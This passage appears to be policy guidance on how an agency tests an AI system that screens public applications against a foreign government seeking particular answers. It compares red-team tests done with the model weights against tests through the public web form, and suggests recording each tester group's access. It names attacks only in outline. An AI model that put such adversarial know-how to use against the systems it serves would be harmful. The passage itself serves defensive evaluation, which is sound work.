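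An agency can largely combine the two approaches. For a system that screens applications from the public, where a foreign government might want a particular answer, it makes sense to base approval on a test in which the testers have the weights. Repeating the test through the web form adds little cost and shows how much the agency's security depends on keeping the weights secret. The agency should record what each group of testers had, whether that was the weights, the prompt, the filters, the training data, or only a login. If a contractor later reports a theft, staff can look up the test result for the stolen files when deciding whether the model should keep processing applications.
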